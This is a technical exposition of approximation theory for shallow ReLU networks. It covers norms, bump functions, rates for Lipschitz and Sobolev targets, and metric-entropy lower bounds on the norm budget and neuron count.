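Some smooth functions on the sphere have infinite norm because λ_k is zero for every odd k ≥ 3. The ReLU max(t, 0) is the sum of t/2 and |t|/2. The linear term contributes only to degree 1, and the absolute value is the same at u and −u, so it contributes only to even degrees. An integral of neurons therefore has no part of degree 3, 5 or any higher odd degree, however large its weights. The smooth function u₁³ − 3u₁u₂² has degree 3, so its norm is infinite.

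Bach's mirrored extension of g avoids the obstacle. With the same sign on both halves of the sphere, g(−u) = g(u), which removes all the odd degrees. This doesn't restrict the target, because the mirrored half contains no inputs. Even f(x) = x³, which changes sign when x does, has such an extension, because x and −x both correspond to points in the original half, while u and −u lie in opposite halves.

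### An exact description of the norm

In one dimension, the norm of f is easy to read off its graph. Each neuron of slope 1 changes the slope of f at one point, by an amount equal to its output weight. The total weight needed is therefore the total change of slope, ∫ |f″(x)| dx, apart from a correction for the linear part. In d dimensions, each neuron changes the slope everywhere on a hyperplane. Many hyperplanes pass through each point, so finding the norm requires working out how much weight belongs to each.

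The tool for this is the Radon transform, which is also the basis of image reconstruction in CT scans. It assigns to each hyperplane w·x = b, with w of length 1, the integral of f over that hyperplane:

Rf(w, b) = ∫ f(x) dx over the points with w·x = b.

Ongie, Willett and colleagues (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, show that the smallest total weight equals, up to a constant that depends on d,

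∫ |∂^(d+1) Rf(w, b) / ∂b^(d+1)| dw db.

Two of the d + 1 derivatives turn kinks into spikes, as in one dimension. The other d − 1 undo the blurring from integrating over a hyperplane of dimension d − 1. The formula holds as written for smooth functions in odd dimensions, and Ongie and colleagues extend it to all other functions by a duality argument. Parhi and Nowak also derived a sharp criterion of this kind.

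This version of the norm is taken over the whole space instead of a ball, and it does not penalise the constants b or any linear part of f. These conventions change the size of the norm, but on a fixed ball, not penalising b and the linear part does not change which functions have a finite norm.

The norm is therefore finite if all derivatives of f up to order d + 1 are integrable over the whole space. This condition is stricter than Bach's, requiring 101 derivatives instead of 52 at d = 100. But integrating over hyperplanes makes a function smoother by (d − 1)/2 derivatives in the mean-square sense, so the d + 1 derivatives of Rf in the formula correspond to (d + 3)/2 derivatives of f, which is Bach's threshold.

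### Simple functions with infinite norm

Consider a pyramid in the plane,

f(x) = max(½ − |x₁| − |x₂|, 0).

A pyramid with four flat faces on a flat floor has infinite variation norm, even though a computer could store it in a few numbers. The function has a crease along each edge of the pyramid's base, and one of these edges runs from (½, 0) to (0, ½). A neuron that produces this crease also produces one along the rest of the line x₁ + x₂ = ½, where the floor should be flat. Only neurons with exactly the same line could remove the unwanted part, and they would remove the crease along the edge too. Spreading the weight over many nearby lines produces a smooth bend instead of a crease.

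The same argument applies to every piecewise linear function that is zero outside a bounded region, unless it is zero everywhere. Ongie and colleagues prove that such functions have infinite norm in general when d is at least 2. In one dimension they all have finite norm, because a crease is a single point and has no ends.

A function with a curved crease also has infinite norm. *Optimal bump functions for shallow ReLU networks* (Wojtowytsch, 2022) uses a structure theorem from Wojtowytsch's earlier work with Weinan E, which states that a function of finite norm is a sum of countably many parts, each continuously differentiable except along a flat subspace. The cone max(½ − |x|, 0) has a crease along the sphere |x| = ½, so its norm is infinite. The theorem allows the cone's tip, because a single point is flat. The function |x| has the same kind of tip and a finite norm, since it is a multiple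 of the average of max(w·x, 0) over all directions w, with a total weight of about 2.5√d.

Radial functions, which depend only on the distance from the origin, show that the smoothness threshold is a real obstacle. Wojtowytsch proves that, in odd dimensions, a radial function can have a finite norm only if it has (d − 1)/2 continuous derivatives away from the origin, which is 50 at d = 101. He also proves that its derivative of order (d + 3)/2 must be at worst a finite measure, such as a collection of spikes. A radial function varies equally in all directions, so it cannot gain from depending on only a few of them.

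Both the pyramid and the cone are Lipschitz. Networks can approximate them as closely as desired, but the networks' norm must grow without limit as the error approaches zero.

### What does a bump cost?

A bump equals 1 at the origin and 0 at every point at distance 1 or more. The cone of radius 1 is a bump, but its norm is infinite. Ongie and colleagues found smooth bumps with finite norm in every odd dimension d ≥ 3. They showed that the bump given by (1 − |x|²)^k inside the unit ball, with k = (d + 5)/2, has norm at most 2d(d + 5). This upper bound holds, but Wojtowytsch traces their claim of a comparable lower bound to an error in a proof.

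Wojtowytsch then found the smallest norm that any bump can have in odd dimensions. The idea is to take a function g of one variable and average it over all directions w:

f(x) = average of g(w·x).

For d = 3, the number w·x is uniformly distributed between −|x| and |x|. At distance r from the origin, f therefore equals the average of g from 0 to r. For f to vanish beyond r = 1, g has to vanish there and its integral from 0 to 1 has to be zero. Since g starts at 1, it must become negative somewhere. The cheapest choice falls from 1 to −½ as s goes from 0 to ½, then rises back to 0 at s = 1, with a mirror image for negative s. The slope changes by 6 at the origin, by 4 at each of ±½ and by 1 at each of ±1, which gives a norm of 16. The earlier upper bound at d = 3 is 48. The bump itself never becomes negative:

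- f = 1 − 3r/2 for r up to ½,
- f = r/2 − 1 + 1/(2r) for r between ½ and 1.

In higher dimensions, the integrals of g(s), g(s)s², g(s)s⁴, …, g(s)s^(d−3) must all be zero. The smallest possible norm is 2 divided by the error of the best approximation of |s| on the interval from −1 to 1 by a polynomial of degree d − 1. For d = 3 that error is 1/8. Bernstein showed that it shrinks like 0.28/d, so the norm grows only linearly with d. Wojtowytsch gives the limiting ratio of norm to dimension as about 3.6, but his formulas seem to give twice that, about 7.1, if we count the kinks on both sides of the origin, as in the total of 16 above.

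A small change to the bump makes this growth exponential. Suppose that f must equal 1 not just at the origin but on a whole ball of radius ε. Then g must be constant between −ε and ε, so it can no longer have a kink at 0. The relevant polynomials now have to approximate |s| only for |s| between ε and 1, where it has no kink. They do this with an exponentially small error, and the norm is inversely proportional to that error. For large enough d, Wojtowytsch proves a lower bound of

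ε²√d / (1 − ε²)^((d+1)/2).

For ε = ½ and d = 101, this expression is about 6 million, while the pointed bump has a norm in the hundreds. Both functions look well-behaved, and it would be hard to tell them apart from their values at a few points.

The exponential bound assumes that f is exactly 1 on the inner ball and 0 everywhere outside the unit ball. Wojtowytsch leaves open whether the bound still holds if f only has to be at least 1 on the inner ball, and how the norm of a bump changes if f has to vanish only on a shell between distances 1 and R. If all inputs lie in the unit ball, the function 1 − |x| is a pointed bump with a norm of order √d.

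Pointed bumps also give an upper bound on the norm needed to fit arbitrary data. Shrinking a bump from radius 1 to radius r multiplies its slopes, and hence its norm, by 1/r. Placing a bump of height y_i on each of n data points, with radius equal to the distance r_i to its nearest neighbour, fits every label exactly. The norm of the resulting function is at most the sum of |y_i|/r_i times the norm of a bump with height 1 and radius 1. For labels of size 1 and points at least a distance 1 apart, this bound is at most of order dn, even if the labels are random.

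### Weighted and generalised norms

Lu and Zhang recently studied whether a different norm would be finite for more functions. They let the penalty on a neuron grow with the size of its hidden weights according to an arbitrary increasing function. For the ReLU, if the penalty grows exponentially or like a power of at least 1, exactly the same functions have a finite norm as before, because shrinking a neuron's hidden weights and enlarging its output weight by the same factor leaves its contribution unchanged. For powers, the new norm differs from the usual one by a factor of at most two. The choice of penalty matters for activations without this scaling property. With sine waves as neurons, for example, a function must have more derivatives for its norm to be finite when the penalty grows faster.

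Making the norm's weights depend on each neuron's position changes which functions have a small norm. Suppose the inputs fill the unit ball, and consider the neuron max(w·x − 0.99, 0) with w of length 1. It is zero except on a thin cap near the boundary, where it never exceeds 0.01. The usual norm still counts this neuron's output weight in full, as it does for a neuron whose hyperplane passes through the centre. DeVore and colleagues use a norm that counts neurons less when their hyperplanes cut the ball close to its boundary. Strictly more functions then have a finite norm, and the mean-square error for m neurons still falls like m^(−1/2−3/(2d)).

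The right weights depend on the shape of the region, so the classes for a ball differ from those for a cube. The pyramid and the cone are not in the larger class, because their creases end or bend well inside the ball. DeVore and colleagues note that nobody has an exact description of the functions that shallow ReLU networks approximate at a given rate when the input has two or more dimensions.

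## How fast does the error fall for a Lipschitz target as the norm budget grows?

A larger norm budget δ allows a better approximation even of the pyramid and the cone, whose norms are infinite. Bach's 2017 analysis bounds how fast the error falls as δ grows for any Lipschitz target. By this bound, doubling the budget roughly halves the error in one dimension, but halving the error in a hundred dimensions takes about 10^15 times the budget.

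### What small ripples cost

In one dimension, counting corners gives the trade-off. A zigzag on the interval from −1 to 1 that runs between the heights 0 and ε with slopes 1 and −1 has about 2/ε corners. Its slope changes by 2 at each corner, so its norm is roughly 4/ε.

Any function h that stays within ε/4 of the zigzag also needs a large norm. It must rise by at least ε/2 on every upward stretch and fall by at least ε/2 on every downward one. Each stretch has length ε, so the slope of h changes by at least 1 from one stretch to the next, and these changes add up to at least about 2/ε. An error of 0.01 therefore requires a norm of at least about 50, and an error of 0.001 requires at least about 500.

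No Lipschitz function requires a much larger norm to approximate than the zigzag does. Joining the function's values at points ε apart with straight lines gives an error of at most ε/2, and the slope changes by at most 2 at each point. In one dimension, the achievable error with norm budget δ is therefore of order 1/δ.

In higher dimensions, ripples can run in many directions at once. A spherical harmonic of degree k and root-mean-square size 1 has kernel norm 1/|λ_k|, which grows like k^((d+3)/2) once k is much larger than d. A Lipschitz function can contain such a ripple only at a height ε of about 1/k, because a taller one would be too steep. At that height, the ripple's kernel norm grows like k^((d+1)/2), or equivalently ε^(−(d+1)/2). This is 1/ε for d = 1, as with the zigzag, but ε^(−5) for d = 9.

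### Bach's theorem and its proof

Let f be a function on the unit ball with Lipschitz constant 1 and values between −1 and 1. Bach proves that for every δ above some threshold, which depends only on d, there is a function h of norm at most δ with

|f(x) − h(x)| ≤ C(d) δ^(−2/(d+1)) log δ

at every input x. If the target is ten times as large and ten times as steep, ten times the budget gives ten times the error.

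The proof represents f by a function g on the sphere that has the same value at u and −u, then blurs g slightly. The blurred function has a finite kernel norm because blurring removes most of g's fine-scale variation, and it stays close to g because a Lipschitz function changes little over a short distance.

To blur g, Bach multiplies its degree-k part by r^k, where r is slightly less than 1:

ĝ = g₀ + r g₁ + r² g₂ + r³ g₃ + …

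With r = 0.99, the degree-10 part keeps 90% of its size, the degree-100 part 37%, and the degree-1,000 part 0.004%. The damping becomes substantial at degrees of about 1/(1 − r), which is 100 here.

The kernel norm of the blurred function is

γ₂(ĝ)² = Σ r^(2k) ‖g_k‖² / λ_k².

Two facts bound this sum. Since g is Lipschitz, its slope has a bounded mean square, which means that the sum of k²‖g_k‖² is bounded. And 1/λ_k² grows like k^(d+3), by the formula for λ_k from the previous section. Every term with k ≥ 1 is therefore at most a constant times

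k^(d+1) r^(2k) · k²‖g_k‖².

The factor k^(d+1) r^(2k) first rises with k and then falls. Setting its derivative to zero puts the maximum at k = (d + 1)/(2 log(1/r)), where the factor equals [(d + 1)/(2e log(1/r))]^(d+1). Since log(1/r) is at least 1 − r, this is at most a constant times (1 − r)^(−(d+1)). Taking the square root gives

γ₂(ĝ) ≤ C(d) (1 − r)^(−(d+1)/2).

It remains to bound the distance between ĝ and g. Multiplying each degree by r^k has the same effect as taking a weighted average of g over the sphere:

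ĝ(u) = ∫ g(u′) (1 − r²) / ‖u′ − ru‖^(d+1) dτ(u′).

The weight in this integral is the Poisson kernel. If g is the temperature on the surface of a solid ball in equilibrium, ĝ(u) is the temperature at depth 1 − r below the point u. The kernel is positive and integrates to 1, and g is Lipschitz, so |ĝ(u) − g(u)| is at most a constant times the average distance between u and u′ under this weight.

That average distance is slightly larger than 1 − r. Consider the points u′ whose distance from u lies between ρ and 2ρ, where ρ is larger than 1 − r. They cover an area of order ρ^d, and the weight there is of order (1 − r)/ρ^(d+1), so together they carry a weight of order (1 − r)/ρ. Multiplying by the distance ρ gives 1 − r, whatever ρ is. Each doubling of the distance therefore contributes about the same amount, and about log(1/(1 − r)) doublings lead from 1 − r up to 1. The result is

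|ĝ(u) − g(u)| ≤ C(d) (1 − r) log(1/(1 − r)).

Bach computes this integral directly for d = 1 and takes the bound for general d from a 1988 paper by Bourgain and Lindenstrauss on zonotopes.

Finally, setting the bound on the kernel norm equal to δ gives 1 − r = (C(d)/δ)^(2/(d+1)), and substituting this into the bound on the distance eliminates r and gives the theorem.

The error from this way of blurring really does include the logarithm. One example is the function on the circle whose value at angle θ is the distance from θ to the nearest multiple of π. At its lower corners, the blurred function is off by about 3.6(1 − r) for r = 0.99 and 5.0(1 − r) for r = 0.999, and the ratio of the error to 1 − r keeps growing as r approaches 1. But in one dimension, the joined-up straight lines reach the same accuracy without a logarithm, so a different construction might avoid it in higher dimensions.

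### The size of the budget

Leaving out the logarithm and the constant, an error of ε takes a budget of ε^(−(d+1)/2):

| Input dimension d | Factor by which δ grows to halve the error | Factor by which δ grows to cut the error to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 9 | 32 | 100,000 |
| 99 | 10^15 | 10^50 |

The curse of dimensionality appears here too, in the size of the weights. Adding neurons does not remove it, because the theorem already allows infinitely many.

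Every step of the proof bounds the kernel norm, so the same rate holds for the variation norm. But the proof doesn't use the freedom to concentrate weight on a few well-chosen neurons, which only the variation norm allows.

For the kernel norm, Bach shows that an exponent of order 1/d is unavoidable even for very simple targets. His example is essentially a single neuron, and its best approximation under a kernel norm of δ has a root-mean-square error of order δ^(−3/d). At d = 99, halving the error therefore requires a budget 2^33 (about 9 billion) times as large. A variation norm of 1 is enough to represent the same neuron exactly, so this example leaves open whether the error for Lipschitz targets in general could fall faster than δ^(−2/(d+1)) under a variation norm of δ, a question that can be settled by considering the number of neurons.

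### Trading budget against neurons

The function ĝ corresponds to an infinitely wide network. Replacing it with m neurons adds an error of order δ m^(−(d+3)/(2d)), by the sharp rate for functions of norm δ. The total error is then at most a constant times

δ^(−2/(d+1)) log δ + δ m^(−(d+3)/(2d)).

A larger budget shrinks the first term and increases the second, because m neurons approximate a function of large norm less well. Bach balances the two by choosing

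δ = m^((d+1)/(2d)).

The first term becomes m^(−1/d) up to the logarithm, and the second becomes m^((d+1−d−3)/(2d)) = m^(−1/d). So m neurons approximate any Lipschitz function with an error of order m^(−1/d) log m at every input.

For large d, the budget in this formula is slightly more than √m, so the average output weight is slightly more than 1/√m. With a million neurons, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the budget is about 2,000 and the error is 0.25 at d = 10. At d = 100, the budget is about 1,100 and the error is 0.87. For comparison, a constant function equal to f(0) has an error of at most 1, since every point of the unit ball is within distance 1 of the centre.

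The simpler sampling bound δ/√m would give an error of m^(−1/(d+3)). At that rate, halving the error would take 2^(d+3) times as many neurons, versus 2^d times under the sharp rate. The sharp rate therefore reduces the growth in neurons per halving by a factor of 8 in every dimension, which is useful but small compared with 2^d.

Petrushev had already established the rate m^(−1/d) for mean squared error in 1998. Bach's version holds at every input and also bounds the weights, which the estimation error depends on. Mao, Siegel and Xu (2025), in *Approximation Rates for Shallow ReLU^k Neural Networks on Sobolev Spaces*, note that because of a minor error, Bach's proof of the neuron rate is correct only for d ≥ 4. Bach probably overlooked a logarithmic factor in Matoušek's theorem that Siegel later removed.

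### Why the exponents cannot improve

A grid with m cells also approximates a Lipschitz function to within order m^(−1/d), so for a worst-case Lipschitz target, a network with one hidden layer has the same exponent as this crude method. Bach cites a 1989 theorem to show that no better exponent is possible. But Yang and Zhou point out that this theorem applies only if the network's parameters vary continuously with the target, and some constructions in the literature violate that condition.

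The lower bound instead uses an argument about sign patterns. The cones from the argument against grid methods, one pointing up or down in each of N cells of side N^(−1/d), give 2^N Lipschitz functions. If a network's error is below the height of the cones, its output must have the right sign at all N centres. But networks with m neurons can produce all 2^N sign patterns at N points only if N is at most of order m log m. With more cells than that, there is some pattern they cannot produce, and the error for that target is at least the height of the cones, which is half the side of a cell. The worst-case error is therefore at least of order (m log m)^(−1/d).

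This lower bound on the number of neurons also implies a lower bound on the norm budget. Suppose a norm of δ were enough for an error of δ^(−a), with a larger than 2/(d + 1). Balancing this error against the error added by using only m neurons would then give a rate better than m^(−1/d), which the sign-pattern argument rules out. So the exponent 2/(d + 1) is the best possible for the variation norm as well as for the kernel norm. Across the whole class of Lipschitz targets, choosing the neurons freely reduces the required budget by at most constant and logarithmic factors, though it can help greatly with particular targets.

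### Targets with more derivatives

Yang and Zhou remove the logarithm from Bach's theorem and extend it to any positive degree of smoothness β. The Lipschitz case is β = 1. For β = 2.5, the first and second derivatives must be bounded, and the second derivatives at two points may differ by at most a constant times the square root of the distance between them.

Bach's damping does not give a better order of error for smoother targets. It multiplies the degree-2 part by r², so even a polynomial as smooth as u₁² − u₂² has an error of order 1 − r. Yang and Zhou instead multiply the degree-k part by χ(k/K), where χ is a smooth function that equals 1 on [0, 1], then falls to 0 at 2 and stays there. This leaves all degrees up to K unchanged and gives a polynomial of degree less than 2K.

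This operation is also a weighted average over the sphere, but its weights fall off much faster with distance than those of the Poisson kernel, so distant points no longer contribute a logarithmic factor to the error. Some of the weights are negative, which allows errors to cancel when g is smooth. The error is of order K^(−β) at every input.

The kernel norm grows with K. Its square is at most a constant times the sum of k^(d+3)‖g_k‖² over the degrees below 2K, and smoothness β limits this sum to order K^(d+3−2β) when β is less than (d + 3)/2. The norm is therefore of order K^((d+3−2β)/2). Setting this equal to δ and eliminating K gives an error of order

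δ^(−2β/(d+3−2β)).

For β = 1 this is Bach's δ^(−2/(d+1)) without the logarithm. As β approaches (d + 3)/2, the exponent's denominator approaches zero, so the rate eventually exceeds any fixed power of δ. Above that threshold the target has finite norm, so a fixed budget represents it exactly.

Yang and Zhou prove that the norm is finite at the threshold if (d + 3)/2 is an even integer. Otherwise, they prove only that the error falls at least as fast as exp(−βδ²). They attribute the difference to their proof method and conjecture that the norm is finite in these cases too. For odd d, where the threshold is an integer, the Sobolev theorem below confirms the conjecture.

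Adding the error from using only m neurons gives a bound with two parts. Up to constants, the error is the larger of

m^(−β/d) and δ^(−2β/(d+3−2β)).

The two are equal when δ = m^((d+3−2β)/(2d)). Adding neurons does not improve the bound when the budget is below this value, and neither does increasing the budget once it is above it. The best earlier bound of this kind for the largest error over the ball had the exponent (β/d)(d + 2)/(d + 4), which is 14% smaller than β/d at d = 10.

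For d = 10 the threshold is 6.5, and the rates for three values of β below it are as follows, without constants:

| Smoothness β | Error under budget δ | Growth of δ to halve the error | Error with m neurons | Growth of m to halve the error | Budget for a million neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | δ^(−0.18) | 45 | m^(−0.1) | 1,024 | 2,000 |
| 3 | δ^(−0.86) | 2.2 | m^(−0.3) | 10 | 130 |
| 6 | δ^(−12) | 1.06 | m^(−0.6) | 3.2 | 2 |

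When the target is smoother, the error falls faster as the norm budget δ or the number of neurons m grows, but the effect is much larger for the budget. From β = 1 to β = 6, the exponent of δ grows by a factor of 66 and the exponent of m by a factor of 6. Ignoring constants, the error with a million neurons is 0.25 at β = 1, 0.016 at β = 3 and 0.00025 at β = 6. If the budget at β = 1 were 100 instead of 2,000, the error would be 0.43 no matter how many neurons the network had.

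These figures compare only rates. Yang and Zhou do not specify the constants, which depend on both d and β. They also remark that when d is large, real targets are likely to fall below the threshold. At d = 100 the threshold is 51.5 derivatives, and for a target with β = 3 the error falls like δ^(−0.06) and m^(−0.03).

### When derivatives are bounded only on average

The classes so far require a bound on the derivatives at every point, while Sobolev classes require only that some power of the derivatives has a finite integral. For example, √|x| is not Lipschitz, because it becomes infinitely steep at the origin. But when d ≥ 2, the integral of its squared slope over the ball is finite, so it belongs to the Sobolev class with one square-integrable derivative.

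Mao and colleagues' main theorem is that every function whose derivatives of order (d + 3)/2 are square-integrable has finite variation norm. When d is even, this order is a fraction, and the derivatives are defined using the Fourier transform. The proof uses the Radon transform instead of spherical harmonics.

They start from the transform's inversion formula, which writes f as a sum of one-dimensional profiles over all directions w of length 1:

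f(x) = ∫ F_w(w·x) dw.

Each profile F_w is a function of a single number t between −1 and 1, and Taylor's formula builds it from ReLU neurons:

F_w(t) = linear part + ∫ F_w″(b) max(t − b, 0) db, for b from −1 to 1.

The total weight of these neurons is at most a constant times the integral of |F_w″(b)| over b and w. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that integral is at most a constant times the square root of the integral of |F_w″(b)|².

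To evaluate that integral, they move to frequencies. The inversion formula multiplies the Fourier transform of f at the frequency ξ = sw by |s|^(d−1), and taking two derivatives multiplies it by another s². After squaring, the total factor is |s|^(2d+2). Changing from the pair (s, w) to the vector ξ uses up a factor of |s|^(d−1), because the sphere of radius |s| has an area proportional to |s|^(d−1). What remains is

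∫ |ξ|^(d+3) |f̂(ξ)|² dξ,

which measures the mean square of the derivatives of order (d + 3)/2. The linear part adds a norm of at most the same order.

The threshold is the same as in Bach's approach, for a similar reason. This proof also bounds the squares of the weights under a fixed, uniform distribution of neurons, so it too would work for a kernel norm.

For functions with fewer derivatives, Mao and colleagues blur f over a distance ε. If s now denotes the Sobolev smoothness of f, the blurred function differs from f by order ε^s and has norm of order ε^(−((d+3)/2−s)). Choosing ε = m^(−1/d) balances the blurring error against the error from using m neurons and gives a total error of order m^(−s/d). The distance ε plays the same role as 1 − r in Bach's proof and 1/K in Yang and Zhou's.

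The result holds for all s up to (d + 3)/2 when the same L^p norm, with p ≥ 2, measures both the derivatives and the error. This norm is based on the mean square for p = 2 and is the largest value for p = ∞. A stronger version holds at s = (d + 3)/2, where square-integrable derivatives are enough to control the largest error. Mao and colleagues give the full proof for whole numbers s. *Sharp Sobolev Sandwich and Approximation Rates of Radon-Domain L^p Ridge Integral Spaces* (2026) credits recent work based on the Radon transform with sharp rates for a family of Sobolev spaces that includes fractional orders.

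The method fails for averages with p below 2. Every function with finite variation norm is bounded. But if d is larger than 3, a function whose derivatives of order (d + 3)/2 are merely integrable can be unbounded, and then its variation norm is infinite. Mao and colleagues conclude that these cases need tools beyond the variation norm. Most cases in which the error is measured in a stricter average than the derivatives are also open.

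### Targets smoother than the threshold

For a target with s > (d + 3)/2 derivatives, the guaranteed error with m neurons falls like m^(−(d+3)/(2d)), however large s is. The sign-pattern lower bound falls like (m log m)^(−s/d), which gets faster as s grows. For d = 10 and s = 13, the guarantee is m^(−0.65) and the lower bound is about m^(−1.3). Mao and colleagues expect the true rate to be much slower than m^(−s/d) and think that proving this will require better lower bounds.

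Mao and Xu (2025), in *Configuration-Dependent Lower Bounds for Approximation by Shallow ReLU^k Networks on the Sphere*, have settled the question for networks with fixed hidden weights, where training adjusts only the output weights. Suppose m neurons are spread evenly over the sphere, with no two too close together or too nearly opposite. Then every target above the threshold with the right symmetry can be approximated with mean-square error of order m^(−(d+3)/(2d)), and the only target with a faster rate is the zero function. The proof compares the high-degree parts of the target and the network. Those of a smooth target decay quickly, but the kinks of well-separated neurons cannot all cancel, so the network retains high-degree parts that the target lacks.

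Piecewise linear functions on a fixed mesh, the standard tool of engineering simulation, have a similar limit at m^(−2/d). For d = 10, the exponents are 0.65 for the fixed neurons and 0.2 for the mesh. Both methods produce piecewise linear functions, but the rate for the neurons keeps improving up to a much higher degree of smoothness.

Liu, Mao and Xu (2026), in *Geometry-Dependent Approximation and Stability Properties of Shallow ReLU^k Networks*, extend the lower bound from the sphere to bounded regions of Euclidean space. As on the sphere, the bound holds for each fixed target above the threshold once m is large enough.

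Below the threshold, evenly spread fixed neurons reach a mean-square error of order m^(−s/d), as Mao and Xu report from earlier work. Training the hidden weights therefore cannot improve the exponent for these Sobolev classes as a whole. This is consistent with the lower bound of m^(−3/(2d)) for fixed basis functions on targets of norm 1. Those targets include single neurons, which have just under 3/2 derivatives in the mean-square sense because of their kinks. The two exponents agree when s = 3/2.

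For smoother targets, training the hidden weights may still improve the rate. Mao and Xu cite a special setting in which networks with free hidden weights approximate very smooth functions at the rate m^(−2), which is much faster than m^(−0.65) for d = 10. Nobody yet knows how generally such rates hold.

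## Can the dimension be removed from the exponent?

No proof can remove d from the exponent 2/(d + 1) in Bach's bound, because the dependence on d comes from the Lipschitz functions themselves. The earlier limit on the number of neurons implies this indirectly. It can be shown more directly by comparing the number of clearly different Lipschitz functions with the number of clearly different functions that networks of bounded norm can produce.

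### Metric entropy

A ball of radius ε consists of all functions within distance ε of some centre. The metric entropy of a class of functions at accuracy ε is the base-2 logarithm of the smallest number of such balls that cover the class. Since b bits can label 2^b balls, the metric entropy is also the number of bits needed to specify a member of the class to within ε. For numbers, the balls are intervals. The range from 0 to 1 can be covered by 512 intervals of radius 1/1024, so specifying a number in that range to within 1/1024 takes 9 bits.

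The metric entropy of Lipschitz functions on the unit cube is of order ε^(−d). The lower bound comes from functions with one small cone, pointing up or down, in each of (1/ε)^d cells. There are 2^((1/ε)^d) such functions, and any two differ by ε at the centre of some cell, so a ball of radius less than ε/2 contains at most one of them. The upper bound holds because a Lipschitz function's values in neighbouring cells are always close, so a few bits per cell are enough. At d = 10, specifying an arbitrary Lipschitz function to within slightly less than 0.05 takes at least 10^10 bits, or 1.25 gigabytes. At d = 100 it takes at least 10^100 bits.

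The set of networks with norm at most δ has a much smaller entropy. Siegel and Xu show that, with distance measured by mean-square error, it is of order (δ/ε)^(2d/(d+3)). This is plausible because, by the sharp rate for m neurons, about (δ/ε)^(2d/(d+3)) neurons approximate any function of norm δ to within order ε, and each neuron takes a modest number of digits to write down. With δ = 100 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, the entropy is about 41,000 bits at d = 10 and 670,000 bits at d = 100.

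Nagler (2026), in *Optimal Approximation of Smooth Functions by ReLU Neural Networks*, uses the classical estimate ε^(−d/β) for functions of smoothness β. The table compares the exponents for classes of functions whose norm, or whose derivatives, are at most 1:

| Class | Order of the entropy | Exponent at d = 10 | Exponent at d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz | ε^(−d) | 10 | 100 |
| Smoothness 3 | ε^(−d/3) | 3.3 | 33 |
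| Variation norm | ε^(−2d/(d+3)) | 1.54 | 1.94 |
| Spectral Barron norm of order 2 | ε^(−2d/(d+4)), up to logarithms | 1.43 | 1.92 |

Siegel and Xu use the difference between the last two rows to measure how many functions with small variation norm do not satisfy Barron's Fourier condition. The difference shrinks as d grows.

### A lower bound on the norm budget

Suppose every Lipschitz function lies within ε of some network of norm at most δ. Cover these networks with balls of radius ε, then double the radius of every ball. The larger balls now cover all Lipschitz functions. So the entropy of the Lipschitz functions at accuracy 2ε is at most the entropy of the networks at accuracy ε. Up to constants that depend on d,

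ε^(−d) ≤ (δ/ε)^(2d/(d+3)).

Raising both sides to the power (d + 3)/(2d) gives

ε^(−(d+3)/2) ≤ δ/ε,

and multiplying by ε gives

ε^(−(d+1)/2) ≤ δ.

The error ε is therefore at least of order δ^(−2/(d+1)). This matches Bach's upper bound up to a logarithmic factor and Yang and Zhou's up to a constant. For smoother targets, the same argument starting from ε^(−d/β) gives δ^(−2β/(d+3−2β)), so Yang and Zhou's rate is also the best possible for every β below the threshold (d + 3)/2.

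This bound is derived here from published entropy estimates. Mao and Xu (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, prove the general inequality behind it, which says that the worst-case error is at least the difference between the accuracies with which the same number of bits can describe the two classes. They apply it to networks with a given number of neurons, and adapting it to networks with a given norm budget takes only a short argument.

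The bound also holds for mean-square error, so allowing large errors at rare inputs does not remove it. We can choose at least 2^(N/6) patterns of cones so that any two differ in at least a quarter of the N cells, which keeps the mean-square distance between them of order ε.

The only property of the networks that this argument uses is their entropy. A different activation function could therefore improve the exponent only by making the class of norm-bounded networks much larger.

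### Lower bounds on the number of neurons

Bach cites a 1989 theorem by DeVore, Howard and Micchelli for the number of neurons. The theorem assumes that the weights depend continuously on the target, and its proof uses topology instead of counting.

A network with m hidden units has p = m(d + 2) adjustable numbers. Divide the cube into at least p + 1 cells, choose p + 1 of them, and put a cone in each. The cones can have any heights between −h and h, where h is about p^(−1/d), but at least one must have height h or −h. The possible lists of heights form the surface of a cube in p + 1 dimensions. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, any continuous map from this surface to lists of p numbers takes the same value at some pair of opposite points. So if the network's adjustable numbers depend continuously on the target, some target f and its negative −f receive the same network. At the centre of a full-height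 cone, f and −f differ by 2h, so the network is off by at least h for one of them. This error is of order m^(−1/d).

The best network for a target need not depend continuously on the target. For example, suppose a function of one variable has two narrow tents, of heights 1 + t and 1 − t. A network with three neurons can represent only one tent, and it minimizes the mean-square error by representing the taller. As t passes through zero, the best network switches abruptly from one tent to the other.

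Without the continuity assumption, the sign-pattern argument gives the slightly weaker bound (m log m)^(−1/d). Entropy gives a bound of the same kind, but only if the weights are bounded. Two neurons with very large weights can form a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 over an arbitrarily short interval. Ramps that rise over non-overlapping intervals differ by 1 somewhere, and there are infinitely many of them, so no finite number of small balls covers them all. Nagler points out that this makes the entropy of networks with unbounded weights infinite when distance is measured by the largest error. The sign-pattern argument avoids this problem because it works for weights of any size.

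The best construction known achieves an error of order m^(−1/d), so a gap of a factor of (log m)^(1/d) remains. Mao and colleagues consider closing it a significant open problem, but the gap makes little practical difference in high dimension. With a million neurons, the factor is 1.3 at d = 10 and 1.03 at d = 100. Nagler has closed the corresponding gap for fully connected deep networks by constructing networks that achieve the logarithmic improvement.

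Approximating every Lipschitz function to within 0.1 therefore requires about 10^d neurons and a norm budget of about 10^((d+1)/2), ignoring constants and logarithms. At d = 10, this is 10 billion neurons and a budget of about 300,000. One network can meet both requirements, as *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants* (2026) notes in its summary of Yang and Zhou's results.

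### A single target that stays hard

The entropy bound allows the worst target to be different for each budget. A fine ripple that is hard to approximate with a budget of 100 may have norm 1,000, so a network with a budget of 1,000 can represent it exactly. The bound therefore doesn't directly rule out that the error for each fixed target falls quickly once the budget is large enough, where "large enough" depends on the target.

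E and Wojtowytsch (2020), in *Kolmogorov Width Decay and Poor Approximators in Machine Learning*, rule this out. For d at least 5, they prove that there is a single function φ on the unit cube, with Lipschitz constant 1, that is hard to approximate in the following sense. For every γ above 2/(d − 2), its error exceeds any given multiple of δ^(−γ) at arbitrarily large budgets δ. The same holds for the root-mean-square error. At d = 102 the limiting rate is δ^(−0.02), which is still 0.76 at a budget of one million. A fixed target is also closer to training, where the network's norm may grow but the target stays the same.

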